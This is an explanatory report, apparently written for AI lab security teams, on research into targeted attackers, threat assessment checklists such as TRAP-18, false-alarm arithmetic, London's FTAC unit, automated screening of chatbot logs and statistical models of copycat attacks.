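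A sample of completed attacks excludes every case in which a report worked, so that figure does not show that reporting is futile. In the Secret Service's separate research on averted school attacks, 82 per cent of the plots were discovered because someone who learned of worrying communications spoke up.

### Threatening and attacking

Threats to the target are less common than remarks to other people. Of the 63 shooters, 40 had a particular person or group in mind, and 22 of these (35 per cent of the whole sample) had threatened or confronted the target. In the Secret Service's sample, 41 of 180 attackers (23 per cent) had made threats against the person or group they later attacked. Only 16 of those 41 had mentioned a place and 14 a time, so an office that waits for a precise threat will miss most attackers.

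Someone who makes a threat usually wants a reaction, such as fear, an apology or attention, whereas an attacker needs the target to carry on as normal. Silver and colleagues point out that a specific written threat tends to bring police and stronger security, which anyone planning a shooting would want to avoid. Frederick Calhoun, one of the two researchers behind the pathway model, used the terms "hunters" and "howlers" in the title of a 1998 study of threats and violence against American judicial officials.

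The distinction between people who threaten and people who attack is weaker when the person making the threat knows the target. Of the 22 shooters who threatened or confronted their target, 21 did so in person, and only three used writing or electronic messages. Most of the 63 shooters also had some earlier connection with the place they attacked. A man in a long quarrel with his manager or former wife has many chances to threaten her in person, and the threat may be part of the quarrel. The Secret Service describes a doctor who left a hospital job to avoid being dismissed for harassing and threatening behaviour. He had explicitly said he would come back and shoot people, and he later did, killing one person and injuring six. A threat from a former employee probably deserves more weight than the same words from a stranger on social media, who has no daily contact with the target and may never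 have considered attacking in person.

Silver and colleagues write that research has found no correlation between direct threats and later targeted violence. Much of the work they cite compares people who were already of interest to a protection team, including people who wrote threatening or otherwise inappropriate letters to members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities. Within such a group, letters with threats may be no more worrying than letters without them. A person who threatens a researcher may still be more dangerous than a random member of the public, since few people ever make such threats. A lab should look into a threat, but it should not rank a threatening letter above a polite one from a man who has already turned up at the office twice.

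### Grievance and personal crisis

Most attackers in these samples felt that someone had wronged them. Silver and colleagues identified a grievance in 79 per cent of their cases, and the Secret Service found that grievances motivated 51 per cent of its attacks at least in part. The grievances usually came from the attacker's own life. A third of the shooters were reacting to something another person had done to them personally, and 16 per cent to an employer's decision. The grievances in the Secret Service's cases included feuds with neighbours, bullying, health or money troubles, domestic conflicts and workplace disputes.

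Someone with a grievance against an institution can attack people who had nothing to do with it. The Secret Service describes a 64-year-old man who believed for decades that a state mental health department had mistreated his daughter. He sued, and the court dismissed the case. He cared for her at home for 20 years, until she died in a house fire. A year later he read the obituary of a former employee of the department, went to the funeral and drove his car into the mourners, injuring twelve. Neither the dead employee nor any of the people he hit had been involved in his daughter's care. Silver and colleagues treat this shift, from wanting to punish one person to wanting to punish an institution or a community, as a step towards violence. Someone with a complaint about one executive or product at an AI lab may therefore become dangerous to people they have never heard of.

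Attackers often had a personal crisis shortly before the attack. In the Secret Service sample, 93 per cent had been through at least one serious strain, such as a divorce, an eviction, a job loss or an illness, in the five years before attacking. For about half, the latest came within a month of the attack. The shooters in the FBI sample had an average of 3.6 separate sources of stress in the year before the attack. In both samples, some attacks followed a particular event, such as a dismissal, a rejection or a lost lawsuit. Silver and colleagues think such events sped up attacks that people were already moving towards.

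These figures do little to single out an attacker, as the comparison with the public later in this section shows. Most people go through a divorce, a debt or a bereavement at some point, and the researchers did not ask how many people under the same strain stayed peaceful. The timing of these troubles may be more useful. If someone a lab already has reason to worry about loses their job or home, that is a good time to review their case again, and perhaps to help them.

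### Mental illness

Estimates of mental illness among attackers range widely because researchers measure different things. Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin* quotes Fein and Vossekuil as finding that fewer than half of their 83 subjects showed symptoms at the time. Silver and colleagues could confirm a diagnosis in only 25 per cent of their cases, including three people with a psychotic disorder, and could not tell whether there had been a diagnosis in another 37 per cent. The Secret Service counted symptoms instead of diagnoses and found them in 58 per cent of attackers.

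That last figure is less striking beside an estimate, cited by the Secret Service, that more than half of Americans will receive a diagnosis at some point in their lives. By contrast, the Secret Service found psychotic symptoms, such as delusions or hallucinations, in 28 per cent of the attackers it studied, and cites an estimate that 3.5 per cent of people have a psychotic disorder. The comparison exaggerates the gap because symptoms are easier to find than disorders, but the gap is real. Psychosis also seems to distinguish people who act alone from those who join groups. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* reports a comparison of 119 lone terrorists with 448 members of terrorist groups, in which the lone terrorists were 13.5 times more likely to have a history of mental illness.

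Psychosis is nonetheless nearly useless for identifying attackers. If 3.5 per cent of some 250 million American adults have a psychotic disorder at some time, that is almost nine million people. The Secret Service found 51 attackers with psychotic symptoms in five years, or about one for every 170,000 people with such a disorder. A lab that treated a diagnosis as a warning sign would be wrong about almost everyone it flagged, and would give sick people a reason to hide their illness.

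Attackers who have psychotic symptoms do not always act because of them. In the Secret Service's study of 173 attacks, 51 attackers had such symptoms, but the Secret Service thought that psychosis had contributed to the motive in only 25 attacks. The defence's claim about the suspect in the April firebombing raises the same question of whether symptoms contributed to the motive.

### Ideology

Ideology motivated a minority of the attacks in these studies. According to extracts from their 1999 paper published on the political science site Good Authority, Fein and Vossekuil concluded that people who attacked public officials rarely had political motives. They thought that, of those who acted alone, only Robert Kennedy's killer might have had a primarily political motive. Yet more than a quarter of their subjects had at some time taken an interest in militant or radical groups. A quarter of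 the attackers the Secret Service studied held a hateful, conspiratorial or single-issue belief system, but such beliefs helped to motivate 18 per cent of the attacks. Ideology and hatred of a group together accounted for fewer than 7 per cent of the 63 shooters the FBI studied.

Studies of terrorists cannot test how much ideology matters, because they include only people with an ideological cause. Even so, Gill's *Lone-actor terrorism* summarises the literature as finding that lone terrorists are not motivated purely by ideology, and that they look and behave much like mass murderers. *The role of grievance in fatal family violence* reports that researchers compared lone terrorists, assassins and people who attacked schools or workplaces, and found that they had a grievance and a crisis in common. Many researchers now call all of these attacks lone-actor grievance-fuelled violence.

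The label is useful because it directs attention to the person's circumstances, but it could also lead an analyst to discount what attackers believe. Beliefs can affect whom an angry man blames. A person who has lost his job and believes that AI labs are about to kill everyone is more likely to target a lab than his former manager, whether the job loss or the belief came first. Case studies cannot easily separate the effects of circumstances and beliefs. The study of the man who shot people at Aarhus University in Denmark found rejection, a poor background, several grievances, violent fantasies and signs of depression, but by its own account its data could not show how much each had contributed.

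Attackers also appear to seek fame less often than people assume. Amman's co-author says the near absence of this motive was their study's most striking finding, and the Secret Service identified it in 10 of 173 attacks. Keeping an attacker's name out of the news may still make sense as a way to discourage imitators.

### Companies and technology as targets

Many attackers chose a business, though most were angry about something other than what the business made. Half of the 173 attacks studied by the Secret Service took place at least partly at businesses, many of them restaurants and shops. In 22 attacks the attacker was a current or former employee of the place, and in 16 a customer or client. Workplace grievances played a part in 18. Among the adult shooters in the FBI sample, 35 per cent attacked a place where they worked or had worked.

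An AI lab needs to consider its own staff, contractors, rejected applicants and users as well as hostile strangers. Employees already know the building, while shooters with no connection to a site were more likely to research or watch it first, so a receptionist may notice a stranger who keeps coming back. Colleagues and managers are likely to notice a change in an employee, and for this group, handling dismissals and complaints decently may do more good than a guard.

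Guards and police influence some attackers' choices. In 2018 a man killed five employees of a newspaper after years of litigation against it. He resented something it had published about him, and it is fairly common for a member of the public to resent a company in this way. He had first considered attacking a court but dropped the idea because of the police there. Protecting one place can shift the danger to another with fewer defences.

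Hostility to technology itself hardly appears in the large samples. The Secret Service's list of single-issue causes includes abortion, gun rights and animal rights, but not technology. When technology does appear, it is often part of a delusion. A ride-hailing driver who killed six people in 2016 told investigators that the company's app had taken control of his mind and body. Another attacker believed that several companies were stalking him online. Neither man had a theory of industrial society, and a search for anti-technology literature would not have found them. The man in Florida who thought that OpenAI had killed a chatbot persona is more like them than like an activist.

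Anti-technology extremism, in the narrower sense, is the belief that modern technology is harmful enough to justify violence against the people or things that produce it. The Unabomber is its best-known example, and much of what people know about it still comes from his seventeen-year campaign. Mauro Lubrano's theory connects the Tesla vandalism with the violence of 2026 and can explain why people with different complaints choose similar targets. But the complaints differ so much that a category covering them all may describe only the same dislike of powerful technology companies that millions of peaceful people have.

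As more cases come to court, they can be compared with the older studies to test the theory. If anti-technology beliefs drive attacks by themselves, attackers should have few private troubles and a long commitment to the cause. If the beliefs mostly give direction to an existing grievance, attackers should resemble those in the older studies, with a job loss, a break-up or an illness in the year before the attack. The evidence so far on the firebombing suspect is mixed. He had been interested in AI risk for about two years, but his lawyers describe a mental health crisis in the months before the attack.

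### Lone attackers and digital milieus

Researchers disagree about whether to call these attackers lone. Nearly all of them act alone at the scene, as in 168 of the 173 attacks the Secret Service studied, so the dispute is about the months beforehand. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) argues against the category altogether, and its subtitle calls it a typology "that should not have been". *Scattered Attacks*, an article on the collective side of lone-actor terrorism, discusses the recurrent finding that most such people are "not that alone". Many identify with a political movement, know people in radical networks or have taken part in a radical group in the past. Lubrano objects to calling the AI attackers lone wolves for the same reason.

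A 14-year-old in the Secret Service's study found such an environment in an online group that shared his interest in school attacks. He later said it was the first time that people had wanted to talk to him. He told the group whom he would attack first and, on the day of the attack, exactly when he would leave the house. He then killed a child at his old primary school and injured two other people.

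Other evidence makes online communities look less important. The Secret Service identified only six attackers (3 per cent) who had become radicalised through online engagement, and Gill calls "online radicalisation" a misnomer. Just over a quarter of the shooters in the FBI study had significant online contact with anyone in the year before their attack, although those cases end in 2013 and the figure would surely be higher now. Nearly 30 per cent of the attackers in the Secret Service study were withdrawn or antisocial, but attackers are rarely completely isolated. All 63 shooters in the FBI study either lived with someone or had significant contact with at least one other person.

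Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks what the other people did. Direct help would make the attack a conspiracy, which is different from encouragement or mere membership of a forum where most people oppose violence. If the moderators of the two activist chat servers are right, the firebombing suspect belonged to an online community that tried to restrain him. But Dawn reports that commentators on TikTok played down or justified the attacks, comparing the attackers to the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. These commentators may influence the next attacker more than any organised group does, though nobody has shown that they influenced this suspect.

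The idea of a milieu suggests that other people may hold information that could stop an attack, which is a reason for security teams to make it easy for them to call. It could also become an excuse for collecting information on everyone in the milieu, but contact with extremists or their propaganda is too common to identify an attacker. In *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the public, 11 per cent said they had interacted with extremists online and 12 per cent said they had looked at propaganda by lone terrorists. A few hundred people in an activist forum will include many with such contact and, almost always, no attacker.

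### Hindsight and the people who never attacked

Once an attack has happened, ordinary events in the attacker's past look like warnings. A neighbour remembers that he had stopped saying hello, and detectives who have found a plan read his old messages differently from the friends who received them. Silver and colleagues tried to limit this bias by counting a behaviour only if the files documented that someone had felt real unease, but the files still consist largely of interviews conducted after the shooting.

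Broad categories of warning behaviour make it harder to pick out future attackers. The Secret Service found that all 180 attackers it studied had caused concern, communicated something worrying, changed their behaviour or visibly planned the attack. The changes it lists include growing a beard, sleeping more and becoming nicer. A large part of any town's population would fit these categories. The agency says that most people who behave in these ways will never attack, and that it does not use the behaviours to predict violence.

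Police files contain more detail than newspaper reports, but only for some cases. The 63 shootings that Silver and colleagues could use had more deaths on average than the 97 they left out, were more likely to end in the shooter's suicide, and more often took place in schools or houses of worship. We can therefore learn little from them about shootings with thin files. The British study *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* used non-public records and found that the vast majority of lone terrorists had shown a grievance, growing intent, growing capability and signs of planning. This supports the pathway model and suggests that studies based on press reports miss some of the steps. But the study covers only people who attacked or whom police arrested before they could attack.

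The more serious gap is that the studies leave out people who had the same traits and did not attack. Suppose that 42 per cent of attackers had threatened to harm someone. To work out how much a threat changes the odds of an attack, a researcher also needs the share of non-attackers who have made one. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio, and multiplying the initial odds by that ratio gives the odds for a person who has made a threat. If threats are equally common among non-attackers, the ratio is one and a threat does not help predict an attack, however many attackers made one.

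Clemmow and colleagues tried to measure the second share. They compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 adults from an online research panel, aged 18 to 50 and living in Britain, the United States or western Europe. They worried that people would lie about sensitive subjects, so they used an indirect method as well. One group saw a list of harmless statements and reported only how many were true of them. A second group saw the same list plus one sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages should have been the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applied. The method failed, producing impossible negative shares for 17 of 25 statements, including minus 40 per cent for online contact with extremists. The researchers therefore relied on the answers of the 706 people they had asked directly.

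The terrorists were more likely than the public to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder, military experience, a recent job loss or crisis, and growing anger. But the public more often reported many of the supposed stressors, including money problems, troubled relationships, a death in the family, chronic stress, and feeling disrespected. If that is right, several factors that look important in a study of attackers alone are simply common among the public.

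The method may explain part of the result, because the public answered questions about themselves while the researchers learned about the terrorists from court papers and news reports. Such sources usually mention a prison sentence but may leave out a friend's broken promise. Nearly all the terrorists were men, compared with fewer than half of the panel. The finding that attackers had more convictions is therefore more reliable than the finding that they had fewer disappointments, but neither is precise.

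The survey still shows that some alarming behaviour is common. Of the people asked directly, 12.8 per cent said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. The Secret Service's figure for attackers, 42 per cent, is about 3.3 times as high, although the two questions differ and the true ratio could be well above or below that. If one person in a million were going to attack, a ratio of 3.3 would put the chance for someone who had expressed such a desire at roughly one in 300,000.

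Silver and colleagues recommend comparing attackers with people who planned an attack but were stopped, and with people who behaved worryingly but had no intention of attacking. Frontier labs could help with the second comparison if their security teams keep records of hostile correspondents who never came near a building. Researchers would need those records for years to be sure that the correspondents had not attacked anyone, which conflicts with the principle of closing a file once a person is no longer a concern. A lab could remove the names and keep only a record of what each person did and how the case ended.

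## Tests of threat assessment tools and the problem of false alarms

A lab's security team must decide how seriously to take a letter, a worried phone call or an odd visitor without the hindsight of researchers who study past attackers. Threat assessment tools are checklists, based largely on that research, that help with this decision. Researchers who apply them to the same case usually agree, but nobody has measured how often the tools raise false alarms in everyday use.

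### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a friend of the illustrator phones the lab to say that the illustrator has talked about hurting the research director. At *intake*, whoever takes the call writes down what the friend heard, and someone decides whether the case needs a closer look. At London's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC), a police unit for people who harass or pursue politicians and the royal family, a police officer and a mental health worker make this decision together. The unit's own account of its work, *The Stalking and Harassment of Public Figures* (Garratt and James, 2010), reports about 900 referrals a year, of which the unit takes on around half.

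The assessor then *gathers facts* from several sources, because the friend may have misheard the illustrator or fallen out with him. The lab has his letters and a guard's note about the lecture. FTAC has much more, because its nurses and doctors work for the National Health Service and can lawfully obtain medical information about the people they deal with. They may share it with police colleagues if others are at risk. A company has no such access, and the illustrator could reasonably object if it did.

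Next, the assessor compares the facts with a list of *warning behaviours* and makes a *judgement of concern*. FTAC rates concern as low, medium or high. The rating depends on the present situation as well as the person, so a very dangerous man is of low concern while he is in a maximum security institution. The *plan* addresses the factors that can change. For the illustrator, it might include debt advice, a friend who agrees to keep in touch, and one named person at the lab who answers his letters. At a *review*, the team rates him again and either changes the plan or closes the file.

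Most tools for this work rely on structured professional judgement. A guide lists and defines the factors the assessor must consider, but the assessor decides how much each one matters. An actuarial tool instead adds up a score and converts it into a level of risk.

### The TRAP-18 and the WAVR-21

Guldimann and Meloy (2020) define the eight warning behaviours of the TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing possible terrorists, in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*.

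| Warning behaviour | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack, or the start of one |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause while work and social life deteriorate |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, an agent of a cause or a follower of earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack, often as a test of oneself |
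| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to attack |
| Last resort | Desperation, and a belief that violence is necessary and cannot wait |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or to the police |

The ten longer-term characteristics are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies the intended act, failure to join a group, dependence on an online community, a thwarted career, increasingly rigid and contemptuous thinking, failure to form a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, inventiveness in planning, and a history of criminal violence.

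The tool has no cut-off score. Guldimann and Meloy propose that one warning behaviour is enough for active management, such as an interview with the person or their family, while longer-term characteristics alone call only for monitoring. As an exception, they suggest that people who combine grievance and outrage, a justifying ideology and rigid thinking probably need active management even without a warning behaviour. A lab should apply this exception carefully because, read loosely, it fits many angry but peaceful campaigners. Read strictly, the ideology item requires a belief that justifies an intention to act.

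The WAVR-21 is a guide for workplaces with 21 items, including current job problems, extreme attachment to a job, and violence by an employee's partner. Five items are red flags: motives for violence, violent fantasies, stated intentions, access to and skill with weapons, and preparation for an attack. The assessor rates each item as absent, present or prominent and notes any recent change. Two items correct common biases. The first covers anything in the organisation that may be making matters worse, so a lab that has handled a dismissal badly would have to record that as part of the danger. The second covers whatever is holding the person back from violence.

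Meloy, White and Hart (2013) describe in *Workplace Assessment of Targeted Violence Risk* how they developed the tool. They chose judgement over scoring partly because no large datasets on workplace attacks existed. They also report that the most common result of an assessment in large organisations is that the person has no intention to kill.

### Agreement between assessors

If two assessors reach different conclusions about the same person, at least one of them is wrong. Meloy and colleagues trained police officers, mental health professionals and human resources staff for one day, and eleven of them then used a 21-item tool to rate the same twelve real cases. The researchers measured agreement with a correlation on which values below 0.4 count as poor and those above 0.75 as excellent. Agreement was 0.67 for the number of risk factors present, but 0.58 for the risk of workplace violence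 and 0.57 for the risk of serious harm. It was poor on eight items, possibly because the cases were too similar on those items for a fair test. The study did not test whether the ratings were right. Two of the three researchers profit from sales of the tool.

*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 studies of six tools, published up to the end of 2021. Researchers who scored the same TRAP-18 cases agreed closely, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.90 in two of the studies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Practitioners agreed less closely with another tool, the ERG22+, which British prison and probation staff use. When 33 practitioners rated two cases, the average kappas were 0.47 and 0.59.

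Missing information is another source of error. In a study of 77 lone-actor terrorists, researchers working from public sources could not score about half of the TRAP-18 items in the average case. A lab looking into a stranger would often have similar gaps, and it should record the items it cannot score as unknown instead of absent.

### Attackers compared with other people

The table lists the main comparisons for the TRAP-18 that Guldimann and Meloy or Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues report.

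| Attackers or violent offenders | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 American "sovereign citizens" (anti-government extremists) who had acted violently or dangerously | 28 who had committed non-violent crimes | Total score classified 75.9% correctly |
| 33 North American terrorists | 23 people whom security services had worried about and successfully managed | About half of the 18 items differed, but the total score correlated only weakly with attacking (r = 0.21) |
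| 2 people in a Spanish study who committed extremist violence | 42 others in the same study | Both scored above everyone else |
| German Islamist attackers | Other Islamist convicts (80 people in all) | An attacker would outscore a non-attacker 88% of the time |

In the first study, the tool classified 44 of 58 people correctly (75.9 per cent) and got 14 wrong. Calling everyone violent would have been right for 30. In the second study, two items, one of them a direct threat, were more common among people who did not attack, so a count of items can mislead.

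Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues pooled the four studies that tested total scores and found a correlation of 0.62 between the score and violence. They consider this unusually high, because well-established tools for predicting ordinary violence or reoffending reach about 0.3 to 0.5. All four studies used past cases, so the people scoring them may have known the outcomes. The tool's lead developer is an author of most of its validation studies and may receive royalties, and developers tend to report better results than independent researchers do.

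The review found no study in which researchers assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. Only one of the 20 studies reported how many people a tool wrongly flagged or missed, and it compared different kinds of attackers with each other. There are therefore no reliable false-alarm rates for any of the six tools. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues still recommend checklists over unaided judgement, which has done worse in a century of criminological research. They do not recommend checklists as the only basis for an important security decision.

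*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a lab's situation because everyone in its sample had made a threat. The researchers recruited 257 people in the United States and Canada through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Of these, 133 said they had later committed or attempted violence, and 124 said they had not. The violent group reported an average of 5.31 of the eight warning behaviours, compared with 2.05 for the non-violent group. Pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression were the best predictors.

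The rule that one warning behaviour is enough for active management would have flagged at least 91 of those 124 non-violent people, or 73 per cent, because they had threatened their target directly. This test is unfair in one respect, since the researchers had selected people for making threats, but a lab's file of hostile letters is selected in much the same way.

A quarter of the people who completed the survey gave inconsistent answers about whom they had threatened, and the researchers excluded them. Among those who remained, 24 reported homicide or attempted homicide, so many that some must have answered carelessly or untruthfully. "Violence" also included pushing and shoving. The findings on particular behaviours also conflict with other studies. Amman and colleagues list energy burst among the four behaviours that best separate attackers from others, while *Beyond binary*, a study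 of violent and non-violent terrorists, reports that energy burst and novel aggression were less common among the violent sovereign citizens. With samples this small, a security team should not rely on any one item.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a lab receives hostile messages from 20,000 people, two of whom will attack. Its screen flags 90 per cent of attackers and clears 95 per cent of everyone else, which is much better accuracy than the studies above can support. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two attackers and about 1,000 of the others (5 per cent). The screen's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are attackers, is therefore about 0.18 per cent, or one in 556.

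The lab then puts everyone on the list through a second, equally accurate check. If the second check is independent of the first, it leaves 50 of the 1,000 harmless people (5 per cent) and 1.62 of the 1.8 attackers (90 per cent). The list is down to about 52 people, with a positive predictive value of 3.1 per cent. The chance that both attackers are still on the list is 0.81 × 0.81, or about 66 per cent, so there is about a one in three chance that the lab has cleared at least one of them, and neither check can catch an attacker who never writes.

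A screen with more realistic accuracy would do much worse. If it were right about 76 per cent of attackers and 76 per cent of everyone else, roughly the figure for the sovereign citizens, it would flag about 4,800 people, of whom about one in 3,200 would be an attacker.

The same tools are far more useful when a friend or relative has reported a specific worry about someone than when they are used to screen mail. If one in 100 of the people reported in this way would go on to attack, the first screen would have a positive predictive value of 15 per cent.

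### Why the second check is not independent

The figure of 3.1 per cent depends on the second check's mistakes being independent of the first's. In practice, the second check is likely to repeat many of the same mistakes. The 1,000 harmless people are on the list because something about them looked alarming, and a second reviewer who reads the same message, with the same training and the same list of warning behaviours, will probably find it alarming too.

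In Almond and colleagues' data, 19 of the 124 people who did not become violent (15 per cent) reported novel aggression and 23 reported pathway behaviour. If the two were independent, three or four of those 23 would also have reported novel aggression. The correlation between them, 0.55, implies that about 13 did. Harmless people who showed one of these signs were thus far more likely to show the other too. The true correlation may be lower, because people answered every question in a single survey, which tends to make answers more alike.

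If the second check cleared only half of the harmless people, instead of 95 per cent, about 500 would remain alongside 1.62 attackers. The positive predictive value would be 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the figure for independent checks. To be more independent of the first check, the second has to use different information. The first reviewer might see only the message, and the second might speak to a relative or ask police whether the sender has travelled to the lab's city. Two people should also rate a case separately before they discuss it.

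### What to do with the people on the list

Even under the generous assumptions, 50 of the 52 people on the final list are harmless to the lab. A response is therefore sensible only if the lab would be willing to apply it to 50 innocent people in order to reach one or two dangerous ones. Sensible responses include answering a letter, having a conversation, offering to put someone in touch with a doctor, and reviewing the case again in a month. A lawsuit, a call to the person's employer or a police raid is sensible only if the facts of the case justify it.

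Some of the people on the list who will never attack the lab will still be ill, or in danger of hurting themselves or their families. Garratt and James report that FTAC's work protected the public, and the families and neighbours of the people it dealt with, more than it protected public figures. Helping the people on the list can therefore be worthwhile even if none of them would ever have attacked the lab.

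### Outcomes in London

FTAC began work in October 2006, and its first evaluation covered the first 100 people it rated as medium or high concern. Psychiatric hospitals admitted 53 of them compulsorily and four voluntarily. Community mental health services took on another 26, and two cases ended in arrest and prosecution. By the end of the first year the unit had lowered its rating to low concern for 80 people, including 11 of the 21 it had rated high. In 94 cases the behaviour that led to the referral had stopped completely.

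One man had sent anonymous threatening letters to a senior police officer and members of the royal family for a year. After fingerprints identified him, FTAC told his local mental health team, which already knew him, about the letters, and the team tightened his treatment. He apologised, and the letters stopped.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the change FTAC caused. The evaluation had no comparison group, and some people would have calmed down anyway, because police and politicians' offices tend to refer them when their behaviour is at its worst. The unit also rated its own cases, and a person on a locked ward counts as less of a concern just because he is there. A year is also a short time to study people whose obsessions can last decades.

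The London model would be difficult for a lab to copy because a company cannot order compulsory admission, a severe measure that is defensible only because the person is ill and doctors have assessed them. A lab's correspondents also may not resemble FTAC's, most of whom had a serious mental illness. A man who has lost his job to automation, for example, may need work more than treatment. But the model has spread to other police forces. *Assessing and managing the threat posed by fixated persons in Australia* (Pathe, Lowry and colleagues, 2015) describes a joint police and health service unit that opened in Queensland in July 2013. Where such a unit exists, a lab can refer a case to it and leave the medical questions to people with the training and legal authority to handle them.

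### Counting attacks that did not happen

If a person receives help and does not attack, nobody can tell whether they would have attacked without it. Guldimann and Meloy call this the paradox of the work. An intervention stops some of the people who do not attack afterwards, but others would never have attacked anyway, and the second group is probably much larger, given the arithmetic above.

In principle, a trial could settle the question by helping some people and not others, but no ethics committee would let researchers withhold help from people they thought might kill someone. The trial would also have to be large. If 3 per cent of those on a list would attack, and help halved that share, it would need about 1,500 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which is nearly seven years of FTAC's active cases. If only one in 1,000 would attack,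 it would need about 47,000 in each group.

Researchers therefore measure things that happen more often, such as whether the letters stop or whether the person comes back to the building. FTAC introduced its concern ratings partly for this purpose. These measures are useful, but a man who stops writing may have lost interest or may be just as dangerous as before. A follow-up call some months later, to him or to someone who knows him, is an easy way to find out which.

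### Automated screening of messages and chatbot logs

Some of the warning behaviours leave traces in text, and computers can scan far more messages than people can. The Swedish Defence Research Agency used some of these behaviours to build a tool that searches writing for linguistic markers of lone attackers. The method's main weakness is that programs usually learn to recognise violent language, most of which comes from people who will not attack.

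Whether a message counts as a threat depends on the definition a study uses. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) presents 30,000 posts from an incel (involuntary celibate) dataset, the social network Parler and political discussions on Reddit. It labels a post as violent if it contains a threat or use of force that was likely to cause harm, but excludes calls for one country to invade another. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a category for chatbot users who express an intention to harm others. The category excludes fiction, role-play, metaphor and past intentions but includes smacking a child, and its example of a match is an outburst wishing death on unnamed people. A program could reproduce such labels perfectly without identifying which writers are dangerous. To measure that, researchers would have to find out what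 the writers did afterwards.

False alarms are a bigger problem at scale. If 100 million people use a chatbot and a program wrongly flags one in 1,000, it flags 100,000 harmless people. Companies therefore add human review. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, in 2025 OpenAI automatically flagged conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others and passed them to human reviewers. The company could report the user to the police if a reviewer saw an imminent threat. This can work only if there are enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Reviewers also read the same words that triggered the flag, so their check is not independent of the program's.

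*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises press accounts of two cases in which Anthropic reported a user to the police. In August 2026 a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told police four days later and banned him. He said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him. In the second case, a Florida woman allegedly wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office and later that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her on a felony charge, and she told them that she used the chatbot as a diary. Both reports were reasonable, since each user had named a target and claimed to have a weapon, but the messages alone cannot show whether either was a false alarm.

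Missed cases are as important as false alarms. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, where an attack had taken place, for not telling police about an account the company had banned the previous June. A ban is easy to impose and protects the service, but it does nothing to lower the danger the user poses to other people. It also stops the company from seeing what the user does, much as the activist moderators lost sight of the firebombing suspect.

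OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The positive predictive value of those referrals is therefore unknown. To estimate it, OpenAI would have to learn from police how many of the people it referred had a weapon, a plan or a history of approaching the target. It would also need to check a sample of the flagged users whom reviewers decided not to report. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a natural place for such figures.

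The same announcement included a milder automatic response. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A novelist whose chat ends by mistake loses a few minutes, whereas a mistaken police referral can bring armed officers to someone's door. An automatic system with an unknown error rate can therefore reasonably end chats on its own, but a police referral needs a person who has looked for facts outside the chat or, when there is no time for that, a message as specific as the two that Anthropic reported.

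## Statistical studies of copycat attacks

Threat assessors deal with one person at a time, but the firebombing of April 2026 also left labs worrying about people they had never heard of, because one attack may make others more likely. Researchers have tested this idea on hijackings, mass killings and terrorism, mostly by checking whether attacks cluster in time more than chance would explain. The evidence is fairly strong for hijackings and disputed for mass killings. There have been too few attacks on company leaders to run the same test.

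### The self-exciting model

Most recent studies use a self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, which seismologists also use to predict aftershocks. The rate of attacks has a constant part, and each attack adds a boost that fades with time. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, build on this version:

λ(t) = μ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

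Here λ(t) is the expected number of attacks per day at time t, and μ is the baseline rate if no attack ever prompted another. The sum runs over all earlier attacks, which happened at times tᵢ. The parameter α is the average number of further attacks that each attack directly triggers, and β sets how fast this effect fades. The average delay between an attack and one it triggers is 1/β.

Towers and colleagues (2015) estimated how much one mass killing raises the risk of others. Their main list had 232 American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, or one every 12.5 days. They estimated that each killing triggered an average of 0.28 others, with an average delay of 13.3 days. If so, 72 per cent of the killings were not triggered by earlier ones, which gives a baseline of about 0.058 a day. A new killing initially added 0.28 ÷ 13.3, or about 0.021 a day, which raised the rate by a little over a third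 above the baseline. About a third of that increase remained after two weeks and about 4 per cent after six weeks, so the added risk lasted beyond the average delay.

A triggered attack can trigger others, so each killing eventually leads, on average, to 0.28 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.39, more. If α, the average number of attacks each one directly triggers, reached 1, the expected number of later attacks would grow without limit.

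Because the model uses only dates, it cannot distinguish an attacker who copied someone from two attackers who reacted separately to the same news. It also cannot show whether a triggered attack is additional or would have happened a month later anyway.

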